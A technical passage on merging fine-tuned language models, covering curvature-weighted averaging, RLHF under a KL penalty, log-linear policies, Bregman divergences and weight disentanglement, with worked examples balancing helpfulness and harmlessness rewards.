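*Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) estimates how closely curvatures match across five versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each fine-tuned on a different skill such as mathematics or coding. The full curvature matrix of an 8-billion-parameter model is too large to compute, so the paper approximates its diagonal with the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser keeps for every weight during training.

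The diagonals were similar across experts. In one attention matrix of layer 11, the curvature estimates varied by a factor of about 10,000 across the weights of each expert, but the mathematics and coding experts' estimates for the same weight differed by a factor of less than 5 almost everywhere. For two coding experts trained on the same data with different learning-rate schedules, the ratios were near one. Mahdavinia and colleagues conclude that the experts share a curvature structure, and that this explains why plain averaging works as well as it does. In their benchmarks, weighting the average by curvature estimates did not improve the score (0.541, against 0.551 for the plain average).

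Although a factor of 5 is small next to 10,000, it matters in Lemma 3. With M = 5 and equal preference weights, weighted-reward training could avoid up to 44% of the soup's loss. The heatmaps show square roots of the squared-gradient averages, so if the factor of 5 refers to the plotted values, the curvature estimates could differ by a factor of 25 and the avoidable share could reach 85%. These are upper limits, and the avoidable share would reach them only if the mismatches fell on the weights that matter most. Still, the plain average scored below a model trained on the full mixture of skills, which reached 0.605.

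A diagonal estimate may also miss differences in curvature. Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues point out that it gives every task the same axes, so the curvatures can differ only in scale along them. It would find no difference between the two matrices with off-diagonal entries of 0.8 and −0.8, for which M is 9. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) cautions that such a diagonal statistic need not be close to the full Hessian.

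The same work cites many studies showing that the full Hessian of a trained network has a few directions with large curvature and many with curvature near zero. M is a poor summary of such matrices because, among the flat directions, the ratio of two tiny curvatures can be enormous without noticeably affecting any reward. The gap depends on whether the few steep directions are the same for each reward. If they coincide and have similar relative steepness, the soup is close to optimal even though M is huge. If reward 1 is steep where reward 2 is flat, and the experts differ in those directions, most of the soup's loss is avoidable.

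Mahdavinia and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning, where each expert learns from its own dataset. In RLHF, the experts can train on the same prompts, and their objectives all include a KL penalty. If the penalty's strength β is the same for every expert, it adds the same curvature to each objective.

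## Linearised fine-tuning with a KL penalty

The shared KL penalty adds the same curvature to every objective, and for one class of policies it also makes the soup exactly optimal with λ = μ, no matter how far apart the experts are. The proof applies a formula for the policy that perfect RLHF training would reach to a model whose outputs are linear in its weights.

### Tangent features

A language model with weights θ computes a vector of logits f(x; θ), one score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. The linearised model replaces the logits with their first-order Taylor expansion around the reference weights:

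f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0)ᵀ(θ − θ_0).

The entries of ∇f(x; θ_0) are the tangent features of x. They give the rate at which each logit changes with each weight, and they stay fixed during fine-tuning. The pre-trained network computes them, so they can depend on the prompt in complicated ways, even though the logits are linear in θ.

Because the interpolation coefficients sum to one, averaging weights averages the logits exactly:

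f_lin(x; Σλ_iθ_i) = Σλ_i f_lin(x; θ_i).

Averaging the experts' logits gives a normalised geometric mean of their probabilities, proportional to Π_i π_i(y|x)^λ_i. Picking an expert at random instead gives the ordinary average of their probabilities.

For the true network the equality is only approximate, and Lemma 4 of Rame and colleagues bounds the error. For two experts with difference Δ = θ_2 − θ_1, their proof expands the network around the averaged weights θ_t = θ_1 + tΔ:

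f(x; θ_1) = f(x; θ_t) − t∇f(x; θ_t)ᵀΔ + O(‖Δ‖²),

f(x; θ_2) = f(x; θ_t) + (1 − t)∇f(x; θ_t)ᵀΔ + O(‖Δ‖²).

Multiplying the first line by 1 − t and the second by t, then adding them, cancels the gradient terms and leaves only a term of order ‖Δ‖². Expanding to second order gives the leading part of that term for each logit, ½t(1 − t)ΔᵀBΔ, where B is the logit's Hessian. This part is largest near t = ½. The lemma requires the experts to be close to each other, but both may be far from θ_0.

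Fine-tuning may leave the region where the linearised model is accurate. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested this in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They fine-tuned CLIP in the usual way on eight image-classification tasks, then inserted each task vector into the linearised network. Accuracy was significantly lower than in the original network at every model size, so fine-tuning had used the network's non-linearity. They also fine-tuned the linearised network itself, which avoids the mismatch and makes averaging exact at any distance.

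For language models, *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) assumes that the first-order expansion holds, on the grounds that each weight in a very large network changes negligibly during training, even though the combined effect on the output is large. The CLIP result is a reason not to take this assumption for granted.

### Squared error and the choice of prompts

The simplest objective for a linearised model is squared error. Suppose expert i learns to match targets t_i(x), so that its objective is −E‖f_lin(x; θ) − t_i(x)‖². Expanding the square gives a quadratic reward with curvature

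H = E[∇f(x; θ_0)∇f(x; θ_0)ᵀ].

The targets affect where the maximum is but do not appear in H. Experts that train on the same inputs therefore have identical curvatures, even if their targets are opposites, and the theorem on proportional curvatures gives an optimal soup with λ = μ. (With more weights than training examples, H is singular. Gradient descent from θ_0 then moves the weights only within the span of the training inputs' tangent features, where H is positive definite, so the theorem applies within that span.)

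Training the experts on different prompts gives their rewards different curvatures. Consider a linearised model with one weight that controls its output on everyday prompts and another that controls its output on hazardous ones. Expert 1 trains on 80% everyday and 20% hazardous prompts with a target of 0, and expert 2 trains on the reverse mixture with a target of 1. The curvatures are diagonal, with entries (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and the experts are at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The rewards match those in the earlier two-weight example up to a factor of five, so no policy strictly between the experts is Pareto-optimal. For equal preference weights, the optimum is closer to expert 1 on everyday prompts and to expert 2 on hazardous ones. Interpolation can't reach it because a single λ gives both model weights the same value.

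Some reinforcement learning methods also use squared error. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* starts from an objective that rewards each token by its advantage A, a measure of how much better the token is than the policy's average choice at that point, and subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The optimal logits are the old logits plus A/β. One version of the method trains the network to match these logits by squared error. In a linearised model, two experts trained this way on the same partial responses have the same curvature. But once each expert generates its own responses, they train on different inputs and their curvatures can diverge.

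### The optimum under a KL penalty

Standard RLHF doesn't minimise a squared error against fixed targets, because the policy earns its reward on the responses that it generates. The KL penalty nevertheless gives the problem a closed-form solution. For a prompt x, let

π_i*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r_i(x, y)/β) / Z_i(x),

where Z_i(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r_i(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for r_i and substituting the result into the objective gives, for each prompt,

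J_i(π) = β·log Z_i(x) − β·KL(π‖π_i*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π_i*. So π_i* is the unique optimum among all possible policies.

The same formula applies to the blended reward Σμ_ir_i. Since exp(Σμ_ir_i/β) is the product of the factors exp(r_i/β)^μ_i, and the μ_i sum to one, the optimum is

π_μ*(y|x) ∝ Π_i π_i*(y|x)^μ_i.

The policy that weighted-reward training should produce is thus the normalised geometric mean of the experts, with the preference weights as exponents. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) turn this into a method that keeps all the experts loaded and combines their logits at every token. They also derive closed forms for other f-divergence penalties. These replace the logarithm with a different function of π/π_ref, so averaging logits is specific to the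 KL penalty.

A request for a poison recipe can illustrate the formula. Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to a full recipe, general safety information and a refusal, and β = 1. Helpfulness scores these responses 3, 2 and 0, and harmlessness scores them 0, 2 and 3. For equal preference weights:

| Policy | Full recipe | Safety information | Refusal | Weighted objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
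| Helpfulness expert | 70.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 1.25 |
| Harmlessness expert | 3.5% | 26.0% | 70.5% | 1.25 |
| Coin toss between experts | 37.0% | 26.0% | 37.0% | 1.62 |
| Geometric mean of experts | 27.4% | 45.2% | 27.4% | 1.70 |

Both rewards are fairly high for safety information, so it is the most likely response under the geometric mean, although it isn't under either expert. Tossing a coin to pick an expert would rarely produce this compromise, because both experts rarely produce it.

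The formula assumes perfect training and a model that can represent any policy. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, tested how well it predicts real training runs. They trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on separate rewards, combined their log-probabilities, and compared the result with a model trained on the combined reward. With learned reward models, the composed policy gained 0.78 to 1.08 times as much reward as the trained model. The composed policy was closer in KL divergence to the trained model than the reference policy was on all 11 combined rewards.

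The results were weaker for experts trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to a fixed set of preference pairs. The composed policies came close to the trained models' rewards, but on 19 of 32 combined rewards they were no closer to the trained model's distribution than the reference policy was. The closed form therefore seems to describe training on a model's own responses better than training on fixed pairs.

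### Log-linear policies

So far the result concerns probabilities. To carry it over to weights, we need a log-linear policy:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp((θ − θ_0)ᵀφ(x, y)),

where φ(x, y) is a fixed vector of features. When a response is a single token, the linearised model has exactly this form, and φ(x, y) contains the tangent features of that token's logit. (Longer responses involve a separate normaliser at every token, which causes trouble of its own.)

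Suppose that the features can express every reward, so that r_i(x, y) = w_iᵀφ(x, y) + b_i(x) for some vector w_i. The term b_i(x) depends only on the prompt and disappears in the normalisation. Comparing the log-linear policy with the closed form then gives the weights of each expert:

θ_i = θ_0 + w_i/β.

The task vector τ_i is the reward's own coefficient vector divided by β. For the blended reward, the coefficient vector is Σμ_iw_i, so the optimum is

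θ*(μ) = θ_0 + Σμ_iw_i/β = Σμ_iθ_i.

The soup with λ = μ is therefore optimal among all policies, including those the model cannot represent, for every μ and any number of rewards. The front of penalised objectives over all policies has no unsupported points, so the soups cover the whole Pareto set. If some features are redundant, different weights can give the same policy, but the averaged weights still give the optimal policy because they produce the correct logits.

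Shi and colleagues point out that no Taylor expansion is needed if fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer. The logits are then linear in the trained weights, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the logits. The features are the activations that feed into the frozen model's last layer. The theorem applies if the rewards are linear functions of those activations, which is a demanding condition when a reward depends on subtle properties of a response.

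Shi and colleagues also bound the effect of imperfect training. Suppose each expert's log-probabilities are within L of the optimal ones, and the KL divergence from the reference policy to each expert, trained or optimal, is at most C. Combining the logits then gives a weighted objective at most 2·exp(C)·L below the optimum. The same bound applies to averaging the weights when the policy is log-linear. It is useful for experts that have stayed near the reference policy, but it grows exponentially with C.

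Fully fine-tuned language models evidently depart from log-linearity. If a network's logits were linear in its weights, averaging weights and combining logits token by token would give the same policy. In their 2024 experiments with Llama 2 7B models, Shi and colleagues found that combining logits did better than averaging weights on every pair of rewards among helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With all three rewards weighted equally, combining logits gave a 12.8% higher overall reward.

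### Changing β or the scale of a reward

The formula θ_i = θ_0 + w_i/β also describes policies outside the soup. Moving an expert part of the way back to the reference weights gives θ_0 + sτ_i with s below one, the same weights that training with β/s instead of β would have produced. For example, halving the task vector has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Hamidieh and colleagues state the equivalent result for log-probabilities.

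Interpolating with θ_0 thus changes the strength of the penalty but not the balance between the rewards. With two rewards, the triangle with corners θ_0, θ_1 and θ_2 contains the optimum for every μ and every penalty of strength β or more. This is consistent with an image-captioning experiment by Rame and colleagues, in which interpolating the fine-tuned networks with their common starting point revealed only a small portion of the front.

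If the experts trained with different penalties β_i, the task vectors are w_i/β_i, and a developer who wants the optimum for preference weights μ and penalty β has to use

θ_0 + Σμ_i(β_i/β)τ_i.

These coefficients sum to one only when β = Σμ_iβ_i. Suppose β_1 = 0.05, β_2 = 0.2 and μ = (½, ½). The optimal coefficients within the soup are then λ = (0.2, 0.8), which give the optimal policy for β = 0.125. The optimum for β = 0.2 has coefficients of 0.125 and 0.5, with the remaining 0.375 on θ_0. For β = 0.05, the coefficients are 0.5 and 2, which is far outside the soup.

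Doubling a reward has the same effect as halving β, because only the ratio r_i/β matters. An expert trained on twice the reward has a task vector twice as long, so it needs half the coefficient to contribute the same amount.

Some training algorithms rescale the reward automatically, and this can make the policy trained on a mixed reward differ from every interpolation of the single-reward policies. Suppose an algorithm divides every reward by its standard deviation. If r_1 and r_2 are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of one, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.71. Dividing by this makes the average reward 1.41 times as large, so the trained policy has a coefficient of 0.71 on each task vector instead of 0.5.

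Hamidieh and colleagues observed this effect with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, and with DPO. As they implemented them, both methods discard the reward's scale. The plain combination of experts stayed too close to the reference policy, especially with many rewards. Scaling up the combined log-ratios by a factor computed from the experts alone raised the recovered share of the reward gain to between 0.83 and 1.00. On mathematics problems, with rewards for correctness and response length, the scaled combination came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length.

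### A strong penalty in a non-linear network

A version of the result holds near θ_0 for any smooth policy. For a small change in the weights, the KL divergence from the reference policy is approximately

KL(π_θ‖π_ref) ≈ ½(θ − θ_0)ᵀF(θ − θ_0).

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π_θ(y|x)∇log π_θ(y|x)ᵀ at θ_0 over the prompts and the reference policy's responses. It measures how much each change in the weights affects the policy. It does not depend on the reward, so experts trained on the same prompts share it.

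Let K_i be the matrix of second derivatives of the expected reward i at θ_0. Including the penalty, the curvature of objective i satisfies

2H_i = βF − K_i.

The curvatures K_1 and K_2 are nearly equal when β is large, because the common term βF dominates both. When β is small, the rewards' own curvatures dominate, so K_1 and K_2 need not match.

Lemma 3 turns this into an estimate. Suppose that in every direction of weight space, the curvature of each expected reward is at most κ times that of F, in either sign. For β > κ, the largest ratio between the two objectives' curvatures is then

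M ≤ (β + κ)/(β − κ).

When the preference weights are equal and Δ_1 = Δ_2, weighted-reward training could avoid at most a fraction ((M − 1)/(M + 1))² of the soup's loss, and this fraction is here at most (κ/β)². The (κ/β)² bound is 1% when β is ten times κ and 25% when β is twice κ. For β ≤ κ there is no guarantee, and the objectives may not be concave.

These percentages are approximate because the quadratic approximation omits the cubic term of the KL divergence. When β is large, that term affects the optimum about as much as K_i does. The avoidable share still falls as 1/β², because both effects shrink at the same rate.

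A strong penalty also limits how much fine-tuning can increase the reward. To a first approximation, expert i moves by F⁻¹g_i/β, where g_i is the gradient of the expected reward at θ_0. Doubling β halves both this movement and the gain in reward. The local guarantee is therefore tightest when the experts differ least from the reference policy.

Log-linear policies do not need this restriction. By the identity for J_i, the second derivatives of expert i's objective at its optimum are −β times the Fisher matrix at θ_i, which can vary greatly between experts. Suppose there is a single prompt with two responses, and the policy's only weight is the log-odds of the second response. If experts 1 and 2 are at log-odds of 0 and 8, the curvature at expert 1 is about 750 times that at expert 2. A quadratic model with these curvatures would put the optimum for equal preference weights almost exactly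 at expert 1. The true optimum is the midpoint, at log-odds of 4, so the log-linear result does not depend on equal curvature at the experts.

### The common structure

Both positive results rely on a way of measuring distance called a Bregman divergence. For a strictly convex function ψ, it is

D(u, v) = ψ(u) − ψ(v) − ∇ψ(v)ᵀ(u − v),

the height of ψ at u above the tangent that touches it at v. It is zero only when u = v, and in general D(u, v) differs from D(v, u). Suppose every objective has the form

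J_i(θ) = c_i − a_iD(θ_i, θ)

with constants c_i, positive scales a_i, and the same D for all rewards. Maximising the weighted objective then means minimising Σμ_ia_iD(θ_i, θ) over θ.

Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering with Bregman Divergences*, prove that the minimiser of such a sum is always the weighted mean of the points, whatever ψ is. Applied to the experts, their theorem gives

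θ*(μ) = Σμ_ia_iθ_i / Σμ_ja_j.

Writing out the definition of D and cancelling terms shows that the weighted objective at any θ is lower than at θ* by exactly (Σμ_ia_i)·D(θ*, θ), which is never negative and is zero only at θ*. The same formula gives the drop in the weighted objective from choosing the wrong λ.

| Setting | ψ(θ) | Scale a_i | Optimal λ_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rewards with H_i = c_iH | θᵀHθ | c_i | proportional to μ_ic_i |
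| Linearised model, squared error, same inputs | θᵀHθ | 1 | μ_i |
| Log-linear policy with penalty β_i | average log-normaliser | β_i | proportional to μ_iβ_i |

The log-normaliser in the last row is the logarithm of the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp((θ − θ_0)ᵀφ(x, y)) over all responses, averaged over prompts. Banerjee and colleagues list the standard result that, within a log-linear family, KL(π_θ‖π_θ_i) is the Bregman divergence D(θ_i, θ) generated by the log-normaliser, with the arguments in the opposite order. The identity J_i = β·log Z_i − β·KL(π_θ‖π_i*) therefore has the required form.

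They also give the converse, which first appeared in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005). Suppose a smooth, non-negative function of two points is zero when they coincide. If the weighted mean is the unique minimiser of the weighted sum of this function's values for every set of points and weights, the function must be a Bregman divergence. So if a single function of this kind measures how far every objective falls below its maximum, λ = μ is right for all positions of the experts only if that function is a Bregman divergence.

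The converse restricts when the coefficients match (λ = μ) more than it restricts when the soup contains every optimum. In the one-weight model with cubed distances, the loss is not a Bregman divergence and λ = μ fails, but the soup still contains every optimum. The soup can also contain every optimum for particular experts, such as those for two quadratic rewards with unequal curvatures and parallel vectors H_1Δ and H_2Δ.

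Connectivity can fail even when the soup is optimal, because a Bregman divergence need not be convex in its second argument. In the example with experts at log-odds of 0 and 8, let β = 1. Expert 2 scores 0.69 below expert 1 on objective 1, so the experts' average shortfall is 0.35. The midpoint falls short by 0.60 on the same objective, which puts it below the straight line between the experts and violates connectivity. It is still the optimum for equal preference weights, because it falls short by only 0.05 on objective 2, compared with 3.31 for expert 1.

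### Rewards that the features cannot express

If no weights can reproduce the optimal policy π_i*, training finds the policy in the log-linear family with the smallest KL(π_θ‖π_i*). Setting the gradient of J_i to zero shows where this is:

θ_i = θ_0 + (1/β)·Cov(φ, φ)⁻¹Cov(φ, r_i).

The covariances are taken over responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. Apart from the factor 1/β, the right-hand side is an ordinary least-squares regression of the reward on the features. But the responses in this regression come from π_θ_i, so its result depends on the policy we are solving for.

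When the features express the reward exactly, the regression recovers w_i under any distribution of responses. Otherwise, the coefficients depend on which responses are used for the fit. Each expert fits its reward on its own responses, and weighted-reward training fits the blended reward on a different set, so averaging the experts' coefficients generally does not give the coefficients that weighted-reward training finds.

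Suppose a model can respond to a hazardous request with a refusal, general information or a full recipe, and its single feature is the level of detail, which is 0, 1 or 2 respectively. The reference policy gives all three responses the same probability, and β = 1. The helpfulness reward is 2 points per level of detail, which is linear in the feature, so expert 1 is at θ_1 = 2 (with θ_0 = 0). The harmlessness reward is −4 for a full recipe and 0 otherwise, which isn't linear in the feature. Solving the equation for expert 2 gives θ_2 ≈ −1.20.

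For equal preference weights, the blended reward is 1 for general information and 0 for the other two responses. The optimum is θ = 0, but the soup with λ = μ has θ = 0.40 and gives too much detail. This happens because expert 2 writes full recipes only about 6% of the time, so the harmlessness reward falls by 1.20 points per level on its responses. On the true optimum's responses, the reward falls by 2 points per level, and averaging −2 with expert 1's +2 would have given exactly 0.

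In this model the user can correct the error by setting λ to (0.38, 0.62), because with only one weight the optimum must lie in the soup. With many weights, the optimum generally lies outside it. A strong penalty again reduces the problem, because it keeps all the policies near π_ref and makes the regressions nearly agree.

Hamidieh and colleagues use a similar regression to predict the result of training on a reward that is not a combination of the experts' rewards. They regress the new reward on the experts' log-ratios, log π_k − log π_ref, over a sample of responses. They judge whether the prediction can be trusted by the share of the reward's variation that the fit explains on held-out samples. They call this share coverage, but it is a different property from the coverage of a soup. Of the 23 predictions with good coverage, 3 recovered less than half of the reward gain and were no closer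 to the trained policy than the reference policy was. The same was true of 15 of the 27 predictions with poor coverage.

### Mixing preference data

Developers often combine goals by pooling preference data instead of adding rewards, and this gives a different policy even in the log-linear case. Reward models usually assume that the log-odds of people preferring response a to response b equal r(a) − r(b). Suppose people judging helpfulness prefer a 90% of the time, and people judging harmlessness prefer it 50% of the time. The reward differences are then 2.20 and 0, and adding the rewards with equal preference weights gives a difference of 1.10. In an equal mixture of the two datasets, people prefer a 70% of the time, so a reward model trained on the mixture learns a difference of 0.85.

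With unequal weights, the two methods can rank the same two responses differently. If a group with 30% of the weight prefers *a* to *b* 99% of the time, and a group with the other 70% prefers *a* 20% of the time, the blended reward is higher for *a* by 0.41. In the pooled data, only 43.7% of judgements favour *a*, so the pooled reward model scores *b* higher.

The difference comes from the order of the arguments in the Bregman divergence D. RLHF minimises KL(π_θ‖π_i*), which makes θ the second argument. Maximum likelihood fitting minimises the KL divergence in the other direction, from the data to the model, which makes the model's parameters the first argument. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) treats both orders. When the unknown is the first argument, the solution is the point where ∇ψ equals the weighted average of its values at the given points.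 For preference data, ∇ψ is the preference probability, so pooling averages probabilities, while a soup averages log-odds.

The same applies to DPO, which fits log-odds to preference data through the policy. A soup of two DPO experts, each trained on one dataset, averages their log-odds, whereas a single DPO run on the merged dataset fits the pooled probabilities. A gap between these two policies is not evidence that interpolation has failed, because the merged run did not train on a weighted reward.

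## Weight disentanglement and why it is a different condition

A soup scales every task vector down because its coefficients sum to one. Task arithmetic instead adds the experts' task vectors at full or nearly full strength, aiming for a model that keeps every expert's skill with no trade-off. Weight disentanglement is the condition under which this works. In the simplest models it rules out an optimal soup, although it is easily mistaken for a condition under which soups are optimal.

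### Separate regions of input

The definition comes from Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues. Each task t has its own region of inputs D_t, such as photographs of cars or images of handwritten digits, and no input belongs to two regions. A network is weight-disentangled if, for every choice of coefficients α in some range,

f(x; θ_0 + Σ_s α_sτ_s) = f(x; θ_0 + α_tτ_t) for x in D_t,

and the output is f(x; θ_0) for any x outside all the regions. Adding the digits task vector may change the model's answers about digits in any way, linear or not, but it must leave its answers about cars alone. The definition does not require the answers to be good.

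For two tasks, the disentanglement error measures departures from this ideal:

ξ(α_1, α_2) = Σ_t E_{x∈D_t}[dist(f(x; θ_0 + α_tτ_t), f(x; θ_0 + α_1τ_1 + α_2τ_2))].

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues set dist to 1 when the two models predict different classes and to 0 otherwise, so ξ ranges from 0 to 2. In the image model CLIP, they found that the error was low in a small region around θ_0 and rose once both coefficients exceeded 1.

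### Why linearity is not enough

In a linearised model, adding α_2τ_2 changes the output on an input x from task 1 by α_2∇f(x; θ_0)ᵀτ_2. Linearity guarantees that the effects of different task vectors add up. Disentanglement requires this particular effect to be zero, so τ_2 must be orthogonal to the tangent features of every input in D_1, as Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, state in a lemma. Averaged over D_1, the squared change is

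α_2²·τ_2ᵀG_1τ_2, with G_1 = E_{x∈D_1}[∇f(x; θ_0)∇f(x; θ_0)ᵀ].

*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) calls this change "representation drift". The matrix G_1 is also the curvature of a squared-error objective on task 1's inputs, so we can compare disentanglement with the exact condition for an optimal soup.

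For two quadratic rewards, the segment between the experts contains the weighted optimum only if G_1Δ and G_2Δ are parallel, where Δ = τ_2 − τ_1. Disentanglement means G_1τ_2 = 0 and G_2τ_1 = 0, which gives G_1Δ = −G_1τ_1 and G_2Δ = G_2τ_2. Multiplying both vectors by τ_1ᵀ produces −τ_1ᵀG_1τ_1 for the first and zero for the second. The vectors can therefore be parallel only if τ_1ᵀG_1τ_1 = 0, which would mean that training expert 1 changed nothing on its own inputs. (By the same argument, expert 2 would have changed nothing on its inputs either.)

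In a linearised model with squared error, perfect disentanglement prevents a soup from being optimal. The optimum for every μ is θ_0 + τ_1 + τ_2, where both objectives reach their maxima. A soup with coefficients λ loses λ_2²·τ_1ᵀG_1τ_1 on objective 1 and λ_1²·τ_2ᵀG_2τ_2 on objective 2, because it scales each task vector τ_i by λ_i instead of applying it in full.

Whether training produces orthogonal task vectors depends on the tangent kernel, k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ_0)ᵀ∇f(x′; θ_0), which measures how far a training step on x′ moves the output at x. Linearised training changes the output by a weighted sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are functions of the input. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove that a linearised model is disentangled if each task uses only eigenfunctions that vanish outside its own region. This localisation isn't always necessary, since eigenfunctions that extend into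 another region may cancel there. It is necessary when the eigenfunctions that are non-zero on a region are linearly independent there.

Disentanglement is impossible for a freshly initialised, very wide network when the data lie evenly around a ring. The network's tangent kernel then has sine and cosine waves as eigenfunctions. These waves run around the whole ring and stay linearly independent on any part of it, so training on one arc always disturbs the others. Averaging the weights of such a model still averages its outputs exactly.

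Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues estimated the eigenfunctions for a pre-trained CLIP model on satellite images, with photographs of cars as a control. The eigenfunctions' total squared size was much larger on the satellite images that the model had trained on than on the cars. This localisation was considerably weaker in a randomly initialised copy.

### Experiments with image models

In 2023, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested task addition on three CLIP vision transformers, from the small ViT-B/32 to the large ViT-L/14. The eight classification tasks covered car models, textures, scenes, traffic signs, two sets of digits and two sets of satellite images. They fine-tuned one copy per task, added all eight task vectors scaled by the same coefficient α between 0 and 1, and chose α on held-out data. Each cell gives the merged model's average accuracy, with its accuracy relative to the single-task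 models in brackets.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% (76.5%) | 75.5% (80.0%) | 85.1% (88.8%) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, linearised afterwards | 57.1% (81.9%) | 65.0% (85.2%) | 75.2% (90.0%) |
| Fine-tuning in the tangent space | 76.5% (85.4%) | 81.3% (86.0%) | 88.5% (93.5%) |

Linearising the network after ordinary fine-tuning lowered the merged accuracy by 10 to 14 points, so task arithmetic in ordinary networks uses their non-linearity. But the linearised versions kept a larger share of their single-task accuracy after merging, which suggests better disentanglement. Training the linearised network directly recovered most of the lost single-task accuracy and gave the best merged models.

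Ordinary fine-tuning had the highest single-task accuracy throughout, though the gap narrowed in larger models. Results for ViT-B/32 in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (Jin, Hou and colleagues, 2024) imply single-task averages of about 91% for ordinary fine-tuning and 89% for tangent-space fine-tuning. This loss of single-task accuracy can outweigh the benefit to merging. With a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet labels instead of captions, tangent-space fine-tuning raised the share of single-task accuracy retained after merging from 52.2% to 66.1%, but merged accuracy fell from 54.9% to 41.8%.

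The most direct evidence that linearity does not bring disentanglement comes from randomly initialised networks. A linearised ViT-B/32 trained from random weights reached 27.8% accuracy on single tasks. After task addition, its accuracy was 3.8%, no better than the untrained network's 5.3%. Disentanglement must therefore come from pre-training. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) says that how pre-training produces it is an open question.

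### Training experts that interfere less

Jin and colleagues looked for part of the network that behaves almost linearly without being linearised, and proposed fine-tuning only the attention weights. In their runs on ViT-B/32, the merged model reached 78.4% accuracy with this method, compared with 76.3% for tangent-space fine-tuning and 70.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the language model Flan-T5-base, the merged model averaged 85.3% across seven language-understanding tasks, compared with 77.8% for tangent-space fine-tuning and 73.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. Training on Flan-T5-base also took a quarter of the time that tangent-space fine-tuning did.

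Liu and colleagues attribute disentanglement to task-feature specialisation, in which each task relies on its own set of internal features. Under the linear approximation, they prove that disjoint feature sets are sufficient for disentanglement, but they acknowledge that real tasks share features, so the guarantee fails. Their remedy, OrthoReg, adds a penalty ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖² on the change ΔW in each weight matrix, which pushes the columns of ΔW to be orthogonal and have unit length. The argument that this also makes different tasks' vectors orthogonal is statistical, but measured similarities between task vectors did fall.

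OrthoReg raised the merged accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning from 70.3% to 73.4% on ViT-B/32 and from 84.1% to 88.2% on ViT-L/14. Accuracy relative to the single-task models rose much more, from 77.6% to 93.9% on ViT-B/32, but partly because the single-task models themselves got worse. These figures imply that their average accuracy fell from about 91% to about 78%.

Porrello and colleagues penalise representation drift itself. While training task vector τ_2, they add a multiple of τ_2ᵀG_1τ_2 to the loss, which discourages changes that would affect task 1. An earlier method, τJp, needs task 1's data during training. Their method, TAK, needs only the matrix G_1, which the data's holder can compute once and share. For a large network G_1 is too big to store, so they approximate each layer's block by a Kronecker product of two small matrices. They then merge the matrices of all the other tasks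 into one, which keeps the overhead constant as tasks are added. Computing the matrices for all eight image tasks took about four minutes, with 128 examples per task.

| Method (ViT-B/32, eight tasks) | Merged accuracy, α = 1 | Merged accuracy, best α |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.0% | 73.5% |
| Tangent space | 76.7% | 78.8% |
| Tangent space with τJp (uses other tasks' data) | 85.0% | 85.6% |
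| Tangent space with TAK | 85.8% | 86.0% |

Separate ordinary models averaged 90.9%, so TAK closed more than half of the gap that tangent-space training had left. The gains were smaller for language. On six tasks with T5-base, task addition reached 76.9% without the penalty, 78.7% with TAK and 81.3% with τJp, all below the 83.6% for one model trained on all the tasks together.

A penalty on τ_2ᵀG_1τ_2 moves the experts towards directions in which the other tasks' curvature is low. This suits adding task vectors, but it moves the experts away from the condition under which the best policy lies between them.

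### When the two rewards concern different prompts

To apply the definition to alignment, suppose that helpfulness matters only on benign prompts and harmlessness only on harmful ones. The example has one prompt of each kind, a question about train timetables and a request for a poison recipe, and each prompt has two possible responses. The policy has two weights: the log-odds of fully answering the timetable question and the log-odds of refusing the poison request. Both are 0 in the reference policy. The helpfulness reward is 2 for the full answer, and the harmlessness reward is 2 for the refusal. With β = 1, training moves the helpfulness expert to (2, 0) and the harmlessness expert to (0, 2).

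Each task vector changes the response to only one prompt, so the model is perfectly disentangled. The last two columns of the table each give the penalised objectives for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the first, each objective covers only its own prompt. In the second, each objective is averaged over both prompts, including the KL penalty on both.

| Policy | Full answer | Refusal | Objectives, own prompt | Objectives, both prompts |
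|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness expert, (2, 0) | 88.1% | 50.0% | 1.43, 1.00 | 0.72, 0.34 |
| Harmlessness expert, (0, 2) | 50.0% | 88.1% | 1.00, 1.43 | 0.34, 0.72 |
| Average, (1, 1) | 73.1% | 73.1% | 1.35, 1.35 | 0.62, 0.62 |
| Sum, (2, 2) | 88.1% | 88.1% | 1.43, 1.43 | 0.55, 0.55 |

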